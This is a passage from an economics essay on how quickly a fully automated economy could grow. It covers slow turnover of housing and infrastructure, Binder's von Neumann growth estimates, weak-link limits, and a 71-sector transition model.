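*The Destruction of Housing Capital*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, applies much the same rule to American homes between 1985 and 2001. It attributes demolitions either to the home losing economic value or to the land becoming worth more without the building than with it. The homes that were lost had often been in decline for a while, and the most consistent predictors of loss were signs of that decline, such as vacancy, poor repair and low ratings from residents.

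Land also makes depreciation harder to measure, because it is part of a property's price but doesn't wear out. Bokhari and Geltner, in *Commercial Buildings Capital Consumption and the United States National Accounts*, estimate land value separately to measure how much of the building's own value is left. As a building loses value, land makes up more of the property's value, and the owner loses less by demolishing the building.

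Many commercial buildings nevertheless last for decades. The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Commercial Building Median Lifetimes* (2012) gives a median of 58 years for warehouses, 65 for large offices and 55 for health-care buildings. A third of warehouses last at least 82 years. BEA assumes a service life of 40 years for commercial warehouses, so a typical one would outlast that by about 18 years.

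Owners can also convert a building to another use. This makes sense when conversion raises the building's value by more than the work costs, and when demolition would bring a smaller gain. An old brick factory that is unsuitable for automated production might make good flats, and some disused factories have become data centres.

Conversion is common in housing. *Components of Inventory Change* (Eggers and Moumen 2020), a report for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), compares surveys of the same American homes in 2015 and 2017. Between those years, about 142,000 homes were converted to business use or storage, and 107,000 were converted back. Owners also split 53,000 homes into smaller ones and merged 69,000 with others. Demolition, fire and natural disasters removed 325,000.

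### Homes, hospitals and streets

A manufacturer can often build a new factory without demolishing the old one, either on empty land beside it or in another town. Families have less choice, because a new house fifty miles away is a poor replacement for one near their relatives, school and doctor. Hospitals have to be near their patients. Streets, water mains, sewers and local power lines have to go where the buildings are, and there is rarely room for a second street next to the first.

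This kind of capital makes up a large part of all US fixed assets, which BEA valued at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024. Housing accounted for $35.0 trillion (BEA, *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets*, 2025) and nonresidential equipment for $10.6 trillion (BEA's equipment series of the same name).

| Type of capital | Value at end of 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
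| Housing | $35.0 trillion | 38% |
| Private nonresidential structures | $21.2 trillion | 23% |
| Government nonresidential structures | $17.6 trillion | 19% |
| Nonresidential equipment, private and government | $10.6 trillion | 12% |
| Remainder, mostly software and research | $7.1 trillion | 8% |

Housing and government structures together come to 57%. This is a rough measure of the capital around people's homes, because BEA's government structures include military bases as well as schools, streets and sewers, while its private structures include many hospitals and most power lines. Public highways, which carry a lot of freight, were worth $3.1 trillion in 2011, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2012* (2012), or 6.6% of all fixed assets. Even with generous allowances for these mismatches, roughly half of American capital is difficult to build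 alongside.

Americans also replace their homes very slowly. The 325,000 that demolition, fire and disasters removed between 2015 and 2017 were 0.12% of the housing stock per year. Other permanent losses, such as mergers and mobile homes that moved away, bring the figure to 0.37%. The 2011–2013 survey found 470,000 homes lost to demolition or disaster, according to Emrath (2016), in *Data Imply Most Homes Last More Than a Century*, which is 0.18% a year. (More recent figures are harder to find, because HUD took down its reports for 2017–2019 after discovering a coding error that involved demolitions.)

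Pro Builder's *Annual Loss Rate For Single-Family Detached Homes* (2016) reports that slightly over 1% of houses built before 1950 leave the housing stock each year, compared with about half a percent of newer ones. These rates include houses that leave only temporarily. Even at 1% a year, half of the older houses would remain in the stock after nearly seventy years.

New construction added about 2.1 million homes between 2015 and 2017, more than six for every one lost to demolition or disaster, though Eggers and Moumen warn that changes to the survey make the number of new homes too high. So even housing grows mostly by adding homes on vacant plots and at the edges of towns rather than by replacing old ones. But this construction added only about 0.8% to the stock each year. At that rate, it would take nearly ninety years for existing homes to fall to half of the total.

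Demolition rates are low partly because construction is expensive, and cheap automated construction would probably raise them. But even if demolition and disasters removed homes ten times as fast as in 2015–2017, 89% of today's homes would still be standing after ten years. At present, bad housing is also far more likely to be repaired than demolished. About 12% of homes with severe defects left the housing stock within two years, and about three quarters of the rest improved enough to leave that category.

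### Old pipes and power lines

Networks turn over differently from buildings because their owners usually replace them in pieces. A street may have a route from 1880, a water main from 1960 and a surface from last year, so the whole street is never due for replacement at once.

Bennett, Kornfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Infrastructure in BEA's National Economic Accounts*, find that publicly owned American infrastructure has become noticeably older in recent decades and has fewer years of service left. Comparable Canadian infrastructure became younger over the ten years before their study, so ageing depends partly on how much a country chooses to invest. They also note that maintenance and new investment can keep some kinds of infrastructure working for many years. The United States spends about 15% as much on maintaining highways as on gross investment in them.

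For automation, the age of a network matters less than its capacity. A water main from 1960 doesn't limit automation if it carries enough water. If every household wanted several robots and the local power lines couldn't charge them, the utility would have to dig up the streets or string heavier cables. That work would be slow because residents need the streets, and it would be just as slow if the existing cables were only five years old.

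### Whether output could change while homes stay old

Factories, power stations and mines could multiply while most homes stay the same and people go on living in them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models an automated economy that keeps consumption at today's level and puts the rest of its output into growth. Demolishing old capital for its materials would barely speed up that growth, partly because most of that capital is in use and much of the rest is housing, which is no use to a factory.

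Physical capital could grow quickly while most homes stayed the same. Housing and government structures make up 62% of physical capital in the national figures. If they stayed the same size while private nonresidential structures and nonresidential equipment grew by 20% a year, far below Binder's maximum rates, their share would fall to 21% after ten years. Even if people kept building homes at the 2015–2017 rate, more than nine in ten homes at the end of that decade would be ones that exist today. Apart from the presence of robots, residential neighbourhoods might look much as they do now.

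An old port or a weak bridge might still hold industry back, but a company can choose a site with good connections or build its own power supply. Households are much less able to do either.

Services are a harder case than factories because people receive medical care, teaching and meals in buildings near where they live. The warehouse example suggests that a lot of this work could be automated in existing buildings. A robot nurse that can open doors and use the lift doesn't need a new hospital. It could also work all night, so the hospital might treat many more patients in the same operating theatres. Eventually the hospital would run out of beds, though, and a city hospital surrounded by streets has no obvious place to add more.

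Housing would probably improve least. A family in a small flat could have cheap goods, better medicine and a robot that cooks, but the flat would be no larger or quieter. If rising output went mainly into factories and power stations, this family might reasonably feel that they had not benefited from the transformation. Slow replacement of buildings would then limit some gains in living standards without limiting production much.

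Full automation might make it easier to build new homes without replacing old ones. Many people live where they do because of their jobs, and if machines did the work, some would be willing to move to new towns on cheap land. It is hard to guess how many would go, since they would be leaving friends and family.

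## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

A company with spare land seldom builds a second factory beside the first, because it would need more workers to run both. It can hire them away from competitors, but wages then rise until some old plants close and their workers move to the new ones. When labour is scarce, new factories therefore tend to replace old ones, even if they are built on different sites. This is partly why the rate at which old capital is replaced seems to limit how fast automation can spread.

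Investment today reflects the shortage of workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026), and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

Full automation would remove this limit, because factories can make robots and computer chips but not people. A new plant would no longer have to take its workers from an old one. Growth would then depend on how quickly mines, power stations and factories could together reproduce themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, works this out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the source of the 59% growth rate in the turnover table.

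### An economy with two industries

A made-up economy with only steelworks and machine factories shows how the calculation works. Machines are its only capital. A steelworks needs $2 of machines for every $1 of steel it makes in a year. A machine factory needs $1 of machines and uses up 50 cents of steel for every $1 of machines it makes in a year. Machines lose 10% of their value a year. Ore, energy and labour are free.

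Suppose the economy has $200 million of machines, half in steelworks and half in machine works. In a year the steelworks make $50 million of steel, just enough for the machine works to make $100 million of machines. Of these, $20 million make up for wear, and the other $80 million enlarge the stock by 40%. If the owners divide the new machines equally between the two industries, both industries are 40% bigger the next year and growth continues at the same rate.

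Under any other division, the stock of machines grows more slowly. With $150 million of machines in the steelworks and $50 million in the machine works, two thirds of the steel goes unused, the economy makes only $50 million of new machines, and the stock grows by 15%.

Now suppose the machines need human operators and the workforce grows by 1% a year. The economy can then use only $22 million of new machines a year: $20 million to replace worn ones and $2 million to equip the extra workers. The machine works could still make $100 million of machines a year, but nobody would order the other $78 million, so its owners would switch most of its capacity to cars and refrigerators.

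Robots remove this limit but add a cost. If they cost a tenth as much as the machines they operate and wear out at the same rate, each expansion needs 10% more equipment, and growth falls from 40% to 35%. If they cost as much as the machines, growth falls to 15%.

The amount of capital that production needs matters more than how long the capital lasts. With free labour and machines that wore out at 10% a year, the economy would grow by 40% a year. If the machines never wore out, it would grow by 50%. If they still wore out at 10% a year but ran for twice as many hours a week, it would grow by 90%.

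### The calculation for 398 sectors

The 40% in the example is a von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if all output is reinvested. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it. Binder applies the idea to the 2017 input-output tables for the United States, which record what every industry buys from every other. The calculation divides the economy into 398 sectors and uses three large grids of numbers, or matrices:

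- A gives the goods that each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- B gives the capital that each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, such as buildings, machine tools and lorries.
- D gives the capital that each sector has to replace every year, again per dollar of output.

If x is the list of every sector's output and g is the growth rate, then an economy that reinvests everything has to satisfy

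x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The output of each good has to cover what the sectors use up, replace and add. In the two-industry example, machine output of 100 covers 0 used up, 20 replaced and 0.4 × 200 = 80 added.

Finding the growth rate and the proportions of the sectors is an eigenvalue problem. The eigenvalue gives the growth rate, and the matching eigenvector gives the proportions, such as the even split between steelworks and machine works. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees a single solution in which every sector has positive output, and that solution gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

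BEA publishes capital stocks for only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 sectors the capital intensity of its broader industry. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities to the $27 trillion of private capital. This matters for the dispute about turnover because the growing economy then has to build its own roads and water mains instead of crowding onto the old ones. The equation does not include land.

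Input-output analysis has a good record of projecting smaller changes in an economy. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder's economy differs much more from the one in the tables. At maximum growth, construction makes up 20% of output instead of 5%, machinery 17% instead of 1%, and primary metals 7% instead of 0.6%. The American economy would need several years to make that shift, according to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

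### What robots and computing would cost

Binder's $30,000 robot would replace about four full-time workers, so its body costs $7,500 per worker.

The AI that controls the robot runs in a data centre. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a million billion calculations a second. A server with eight current AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. By that estimate, the server could stand in for about 130 workers, since it can run all the time and people work only about 2,000 hours a year. This adds about $3,300 per worker, which would bring the capital needed to replace a physical worker earning $70,000 a year to about $11,000.

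These costs matter little, because robots make up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy and data centres make up 0.5%. Most of the output is the construction, machinery and metal that any expansion would need.

The number of hours plants run has a larger effect. Binder's main figures use emergency utilization, a US Census Bureau survey measure of what plants could produce if they ran far more hours than usual in a national emergency. The survey covers only manufacturing, so the figures for mining, utilities and construction come from other statistics. The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost.

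| Costs included | Growth at current utilization | Growth at emergency utilization | Doubling time at emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 61% a year | 85% a year | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 56% | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 51% | 70% | 1.0 years |
| Also construction and delivery lags | 45% | 59% | 1.2 years |

The final rate would rise from 59% to 95% if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, without stopping for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. All these figures assume that nobody consumes anything, and a realistic savings rate would lower them a good deal.

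Binder also tests a case in which both robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much. Before accounting for depletion and lags, growth falls from 56% to 33% at current utilization and from 79% to 46% at emergency utilization. These falls of about two-fifths are significant, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Still, at these higher costs, with robot bodies at $300,000, roughly what humanoids cost now, the economy would double in about two years at current utilization.

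The test covers less of the uncertainty about computing. Plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000, so the true requirement could be well over ten times the central estimate. Falling computing costs would eventually offset a higher requirement, though perhaps not at the start.

American data don't seem unusually favourable. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation at current utilization for 18 rich countries, using a coarser division into 45 sectors. The result is 54% for the United States, 39% for Germany and 68% for France. The average without Britain and Ireland, whose data have obvious problems, is also 54%.

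### Estimates by other routes

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated, without using input-output tables, how quickly the number of robots could double. Binder says a doubling time of about a year is consistent with their estimate and with several others that assume full automation.

A simpler growth model gives a rough check. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), output depends on just two quantities, capital and labour, and investment can add AI workers as well as machines. If technology stays the same and depreciation is small, the economy grows by more than 30% a year when

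cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of computing at about $15,000 per worker, which requires a savings rate of 20%, an ordinary figure for a rich country. With Binder's $11,000 for computing and a robot body together, about 16% would be enough. If capital instead lost 30% of its value a year, the required savings rate would roughly double. At the high end of the estimates for matching a brain, the model no longer gives 30% growth at 2023 computing prices.

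The agreement between these estimates suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence about what will happen. This is because they all assume that machines can do the work, and almost any model gives fast growth once production can make its own workers.

### Production without people, and with older methods

The calculation so far keeps the production methods of 2017 and only replaces the workers with robots. Those methods suit human workers at human wages, and Binder argues that an automated economy would grow considerably faster if it could change them.

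Automated industry could grow faster by leaving out offices, payroll systems and everything else that only people need. Binder removes these costs sector by sector, and assumes vehicles and industrial buildings would cost 10% less because they would not have to accommodate people. These changes raise estimated growth from 68% to 88% a year, with the largest savings coming from offices and other commercial buildings. The 10% is a rough guess, but a company without staff would probably have little reason to build offices.

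(The starting figure is 68% instead of 59% because this version leaves out depletion and uses shorter lags. It assumes that permits take no time and that construction is as fast as the quickest projects on record.)

The other, more surprising change is that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. For decades manufacturers saved on wages by buying more and better machinery, so each dollar of output now requires more capital. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but the older mill needs less machinery per tonne. If robots and computing can do a job for about 8% of a human wage, as Binder estimates, the older design may be the better investment.

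Binder tests this by letting the economy use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Most goods have changed too much for a fair comparison, but 97 of the 398 sectors have a usable match in at least one earlier year. The safest matches are for goods such as electricity and metals, which Binder can compare in physical units. With only these matches, growth reaches 112% a year without the costs of human presence, a doubling time of about seven months. Adding less certain changes, including better management and cheaper, shorter-lived capital, gives a central range of 100% to 200% a year.

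These higher rates are less certain than the 59%, because nobody has run a 1947 steel mill with robots and old and new products never match exactly. The result still matters for old plant, because a design that uses a lot of labour is no longer at much of a disadvantage if labour becomes nearly free. This weakens the case for expecting automation to wait for modern factories, since people who expect that usually assume that older designs suit machines badly.

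### Tasks that still need people

These growth rates depend on machines doing every job that production needs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that the last few jobs still done by people, which it calls "weak links", could hold back everything else. If a factory can weld, paint and assemble a million cars a day but its human inspectors can check only a thousand, it can sell only a thousand a day.

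The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The lower it is, the more tightly a weak link limits output. At σ = 0 the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions, as with the inspectors. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is above zero but well below one, so extra welding helps a little but can never replace inspection.

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much room this leaves. Let f be the share of tasks that still need people. If machines do all the other tasks in unlimited amounts, and everybody moves into the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

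(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives the result for fixed proportions and for σ = 1/3, which is a little below most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. The last column shows how long an economy growing at 59% a year would take to reach the limit in the fixed-proportions case.

| Tasks that still need people | Largest increase in output, fixed proportions | Largest increase, σ = 1/3 | Years to reach the fixed-proportions limit |
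|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3.9 |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 5.1 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 7.8 |

Binder replies to this objection with the case in which people still have to do 5% of tasks. Displaced workers can take over those tasks, so production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

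The reply is sound if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. An unemployed accountant can probably learn to inspect cars, but only a few thousand people may know how to repair the machines that make computer chips, and training more could take years. A few highly skilled tasks might therefore slow growth much sooner than the table suggests.

The table also shows why partial automation can look disappointing. With σ = 1/3, automating the first half of all tasks less than triples output, even with unlimited machines. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks multiplies output by about 32. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

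Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. If AI continues this historical pattern, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this step "heroic", and it makes the dates very uncertain.

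In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti also considered an economy in which people always do a small set of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. Automation still makes the economy much larger, but doesn't keep it growing quickly forever.

These forecasts conflict with Binder's result less than they appear to. In both models, growth explodes once machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti forecast when that will happen, while Binder assumes it already has. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' expectations largely to their views on weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30%, mainly because automation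 will come sooner.

Another difference is that Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes services such as haircuts, childcare and concerts, while Binder counts physical output. If people keep paying others to look after their children, childcare will take up a growing share of spending as manufactured goods become cheap. National income may then grow slowly, but the number of factories could still double every year. The economist Pascual Restrepo makes a similar distinction between "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for growth, and "supplementary" work, which is not. Mining and construction are bottlenecks for growth in physical capital, while childcare is supplementary.

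### Whether anyone would buy the output

An economy that doubles every year soon makes more than its population could use. In the fastest-growing economy, firms sell to other firms. A steelworks sells to a machine works, which sells to a builder of steelworks. But investors would keep paying for new factories only if they expected somebody to want the output eventually.

Much demand is already unmet. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Cheap production would also create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

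At 59% a year, output rises tenfold in about four years. Continuing to grow at that pace would then require some other motive. Binder argues that competition would provide one, because a country or company that stopped reinvesting would quickly fall behind its rivals. Two countries might each double their industry simply because the other was doing so, and much of the output could be weapons.

Demand also depends on who has the money. People who lose their wages can't buy the goods that robots make unless they own capital or receive payments from somebody who does. Poor households might therefore go without while factories multiplied and the machines' owners decided where most of the output went. That would be grim, but it would not necessarily slow the growth of physical capital. Demand looks unlikely to limit the first few doublings, and there is little evidence either way about later ones.

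### What is possible and what is likely

A von Neumann growth rate is the maximum rate possible under stated assumptions, and it doesn't measure how likely that growth is. Vasco Grilo makes this criticism when introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, "but say very little about its likelihood".

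Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This is partly right, because someone who expects full automation can't also expect a shortage of workers to keep growth at 3%. But they could still expect slow growth because firms can't get land or permission to build, or because governments restrict the use of robots.

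Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, and in 2023 they put the odds of AI causing this by 2100 at about even. They review nine arguments against it and judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI would be enough to prevent it. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints between the 1780s and the 1840s. Binder likewise expects that if one country forbids automated industry, another will allow it and grow rich. That argument is more convincing over decades than over the first few years, when only a few countries might have the AI systems and the chips.

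Erdil and Besiroglu also think problems in controlling AI are unlikely to block explosive growth, but they take the possibility seriously. If people had to supervise so much of the work that they still did a quarter of all tasks, output could rise at most eightfold with σ = 1/3. If that increase were spread over more than eight years, annual growth would never reach 30%.

They are least sure about inputs that investment can't quickly expand. From how often such bottlenecks have appeared in economic history, they estimate a 40% chance that a new one would stop growth from speeding up tenfold. They then lower this estimate, partly because China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so 30% growth would only double what a large economy has already reached. Binder's 59% would add 80% to output in a year, more than five times China's peak.

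## Growing from today's capital stock

An economy could grow by 59% a year only if its industries were in the right proportions, and today's are far from them. Machinery, for instance, would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%. The country has plenty of houses, shops and offices, but few factories that make equipment for other factories.

The old capital stock does hold growth back, because it can't make enough turbines, steel or machine tools to multiply quickly. Firms wouldn't have to wait for it to wear out, but if full automation arrived tomorrow, the manufacturer with the brick mill and the empty field would have to order machines from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

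Those suppliers could use some of their own output to expand, so the shortage would ease over time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long that would take, first with a short formula and then with a model of 71 sectors.

### A small automated sector inside a large economy

In the simpler model, investors build a separate automated sector and staff it entirely with robots. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at the rate g. It also receives a share s of the ordinary economy's output every year, as new machines and buildings. If K is the automated sector's capital and Y is the ordinary economy's yearly output, which stays constant, then K increases each year by

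gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let v be the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital that production needs for each dollar of yearly output. The automated sector produces as much as the whole of the old economy once its capital reaches vY. Putting that into the equation and solving for t gives the time until total output has doubled:

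t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The American capital-output ratio is about 3. The table shows the result for growth of 60% a year, which is close to the maximum rates already described, and for growth of 30% a year.

| Share of outside output received each year | Time to match the old economy, g = 60% | Time to match the old economy, g = 30% | Capital received from outside by then, as a share of the total (g = 60%) |
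|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years | 19% |
| 5% | 6.0 years | 9.8 years | 10% |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15.0 years | 3% |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years | 0.4% |

The top row shows roughly the most investors could divert. Private investment is about 18% of American output, and investment in physical capital, including housing, is about 13%. The rest of the economy mostly makes consumer goods and services that an automated steelworks could not use.

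Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% makes the outside contribution 130 times smaller but the wait less than three times as long, because the automated sector builds most of its own capital, even in the top row. With a smaller contribution, the sector's capital has to double a few more times, and at 60% growth a year each doubling takes 1.2 years. Halving s therefore adds at most 1.2 years. Going from 13% to 0.1% is about seven halvings, which add eight years.

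This matters for anyone who hopes to prevent fast growth by discouraging investment, because a few determined investors with a thousandth of the economy's output would reach the same point eight years later than a whole country that gave up all its other building. Halving the growth rate causes a much longer delay when the initial investment is small, adding ten years in the bottom row.

The model's results at both ends of the table are too optimistic, though. If the automated sector took all new physical capital, nobody would replace what wore out in the ordinary economy. Over four and a half years, the ordinary economy's structures would lose about 13% of their value, which is tolerable, but its equipment would lose nearly half, so it could hardly keep producing as before. The long life of buildings helps here, because a country can neglect them for a few years and put the resources into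 growth.

A very small automated sector couldn't grow at the maximum rate from the start. It would need mines, steelworks, chip factories and power stations in the right proportions, and chip factories can't be built at a very small scale. It would have to buy many of the goods these facilities produce from the ordinary economy, which might not make enough of them.

### The transition in 71 sectors

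The second model deals with that shortage directly. It starts from the actual mix of American industries and solves for the quickest route to the mix that grows fastest. A single imaginary planner decides, at each moment, how much of every sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build.

The planner faces two main limits: no sector can produce more than its installed plant allows, and new investment can use only the output left after industries have used up their inputs, replaced worn-out capital and supplied consumers. Consumption stays exactly as it is today. Net exports also stay fixed, so the planner can't cover a shortage of machine tools by importing more, which one country might well do but the world as a whole couldn't.

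The planner's ultimate goal hardly affects what to build first. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in fifteen years should start with machine works and power stations, and switch to shoe factories late on. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a driver on a long journey, who usually heads for the motorway first, even if it is slightly out of the way, and leaves it near the end.

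Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's output is small compared with what the planner can redirect to it. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the sectors that growth depends on. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect to them, and each extra unit of electricity needs a lot of expensive plant.

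An expensive sector of this kind can slow all the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* calculates a payback time for each sector, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Each sector's payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

Since all production uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. These are the times before allowing for construction lags:

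| Assumptions | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple | Utilities reach 8 times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilization | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at full cost, current utilization | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at full cost, emergency utilization | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

In the last row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries and is growing at close to its maximum rate. So the shortage of machine works and power stations is mostly a problem in the first few years.

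Running plants for longer hours shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Nearly all of those plants are old at the start, so existing factories would contribute a good deal to early growth, and a country that had demolished them to make room would be worse off.

The slow start also delays turnover. If the whole capital stock took 4.3 years to double, growth would average 16% a year. Old structures, depreciating at 3% a year, would then fall to half of the total in about 3.6 years instead of 1.1. The exact time would be slightly longer than 3.6 years because growth is slowest at the beginning.

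In a market economy, the shortage would raise prices. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Idle factories would start up again, and factories might even employ more people for a while. Most old facilities would stay open until prices fell.

### Savings and construction lags

Keeping consumption at today's level while output grows means saving almost all of the increase. In the version of the model with emergency utilization, the share of output saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. People who saw output growing this fast would surely want to consume some of the gains sooner.

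Consumption couldn't rise immediately, however, because several industries already sell everything they can spare to consumers and would need new plant before they could supply more. In one version of the model, consumption starts to rise after a year, and utilities then take about 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4.

Binder also tries fixed savings rates that don't require anyone to consume less of any product than they do today, and combines these rates with construction lags. A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a project and getting output from it. All the results below assume emergency utilization.

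| Largest share of output saved | Utilities double, no lag | Utilities double, half-year lag | Utilities double, one-year lag | Utilities quadruple, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% makes no difference, because the factories that make capital goods are already running at full capacity by then. Extra money would only bid up the price of their machines.

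Lags delay growth by much more than their own length. If half of output is saved, a half-year lag delays the first doubling by 1.7 years, because the lag recurs at each stage of expansion. For example, a new machinery factory must open before it can equip a turbine factory, which must open before it can supply a power station.

Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic if robots build around the clock, and concludes that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years. That lag seems optimistic for the early stages, because most factories now take one to two years to build and the first automated construction crews would still be learning. The one-year column is probably a better guide to the first round of projects. In the model, the doubling time rises almost linearly with the lag, so a two-year lag would presumably put the first doubling at about nine years.

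The savings rates are also high. At a savings rate of 20%, the share of output that Americans don't consume now, utilities take just under six years to double even without a lag. With a one-year lag, the table suggests they take between eight and nine years.

A race between countries could push savings far above today's level, as wars have done. But people who expected to be very rich in ten years might see little reason to save now. Binder doesn't try to predict which effect would be larger.

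### Whether scrapping old capital would help

An economy with too much of the wrong capital might be able to reuse some of it. A shopping centre contains steel, wiring and concrete, and its shell might house a production line. The 71-sector model tests this idea by letting the planner demolish or convert capital in any sector and recover a fraction of what went into it, which then counts towards new plant in another sector.

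Recovering old capital helps only a little. Even when the planner recovers an unrealistically high fraction of it, utilities reach each level only a few months sooner, because most old capital is still in use and much of the rest is housing. Taking down a house mainly yields building work and materials, while the worst shortages are in machinery and power plant. Putting off purchases of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods doesn't help much either, since they make up less than 2% of consumption.

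This is good evidence against one form of the turnover argument. If old capital were tying up resources that automation needed, releasing them should have made a large difference. The planner does better to leave old buildings in place and use existing factories to make more factories.

But the test covers only part of what an old building might be worth. The model leaves out land, so a warehouse on the last good site near a port is worth no more than one in a desert. The test also uses the version without construction lags, in which a new factory is ready as soon as it is paid for. Ford converted its Louisville plant to make electric cars in eight to ten months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), while a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Where construction is that slow, converting suitable factories could save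 more time than it does in the model, although the number of car plants available to convert is limited.

### Why another model gives a decade

Capital changes more slowly in economic models of more ordinary conditions. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, models an economy with AI hardware, which soon becomes obsolete, and conventional capital, which includes everything else. With figures based on advanced economies, if something pushes AI capacity away from its long-run level, half of the gap closes in about seven quarters. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

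A decade is about twice as long as Binder's four to five years, but the two figures measure different things. The economy in Rice's model returns to a long-run level, while the one in Binder's has no such level and grows faster after the first doubling.

The Solow model, the standard textbook model of growth, shows where this difference can come from. In that model the gap between the capital stock and its long-run path closes each year by a fraction of roughly

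(1 − a) × (n + d)

where a is capital's share of income, n is the economy's long-run growth rate and d is depreciation. If capital earns a third of income, growth is 2% and depreciation is 6%, about 5% of the gap closes each year, and half of it closes in 13 years. Extra machines soon become less useful because there are too few workers to run them, so investors have no reason to hurry. If machines do all the work, a rises to 1 and the expression falls to zero. Capital then has no fixed path to settle on. Each new machine is as useful as the last, because the economy can build a worker to go with it.

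Rice's model is more elaborate than Solow's, but most of the disagreement probably comes from this assumption. If full automation doesn't arrive, conventional capital should adjust over something like Rice's decade, but that timescale doesn't automatically apply if it does.

The savings rate and construction time could still make the two models' early predictions similar. With full automation but today's savings rate and a one-year construction lag, the first doubling of utilities would take eight to nine years by the rough estimate above. The economy would eventually look very different from the one in Rice's model, but for most of that time it might be hard to tell which model was right.

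Two other features of Binder's model make the transition look faster than it would be. One is that its single planner knows what every sector will need years ahead and never builds the wrong thing. A real turbine manufacturer would have to decide whether the boom would last. If it tripled its capacity and the orders stopped, it could go bankrupt, so it might wait for firm contracts while the power companies waited for cheaper turbines. *GATE* (2025), another single-planner model of AI automation, accounts for some friction by including costs of adjusting both computing and other capital.

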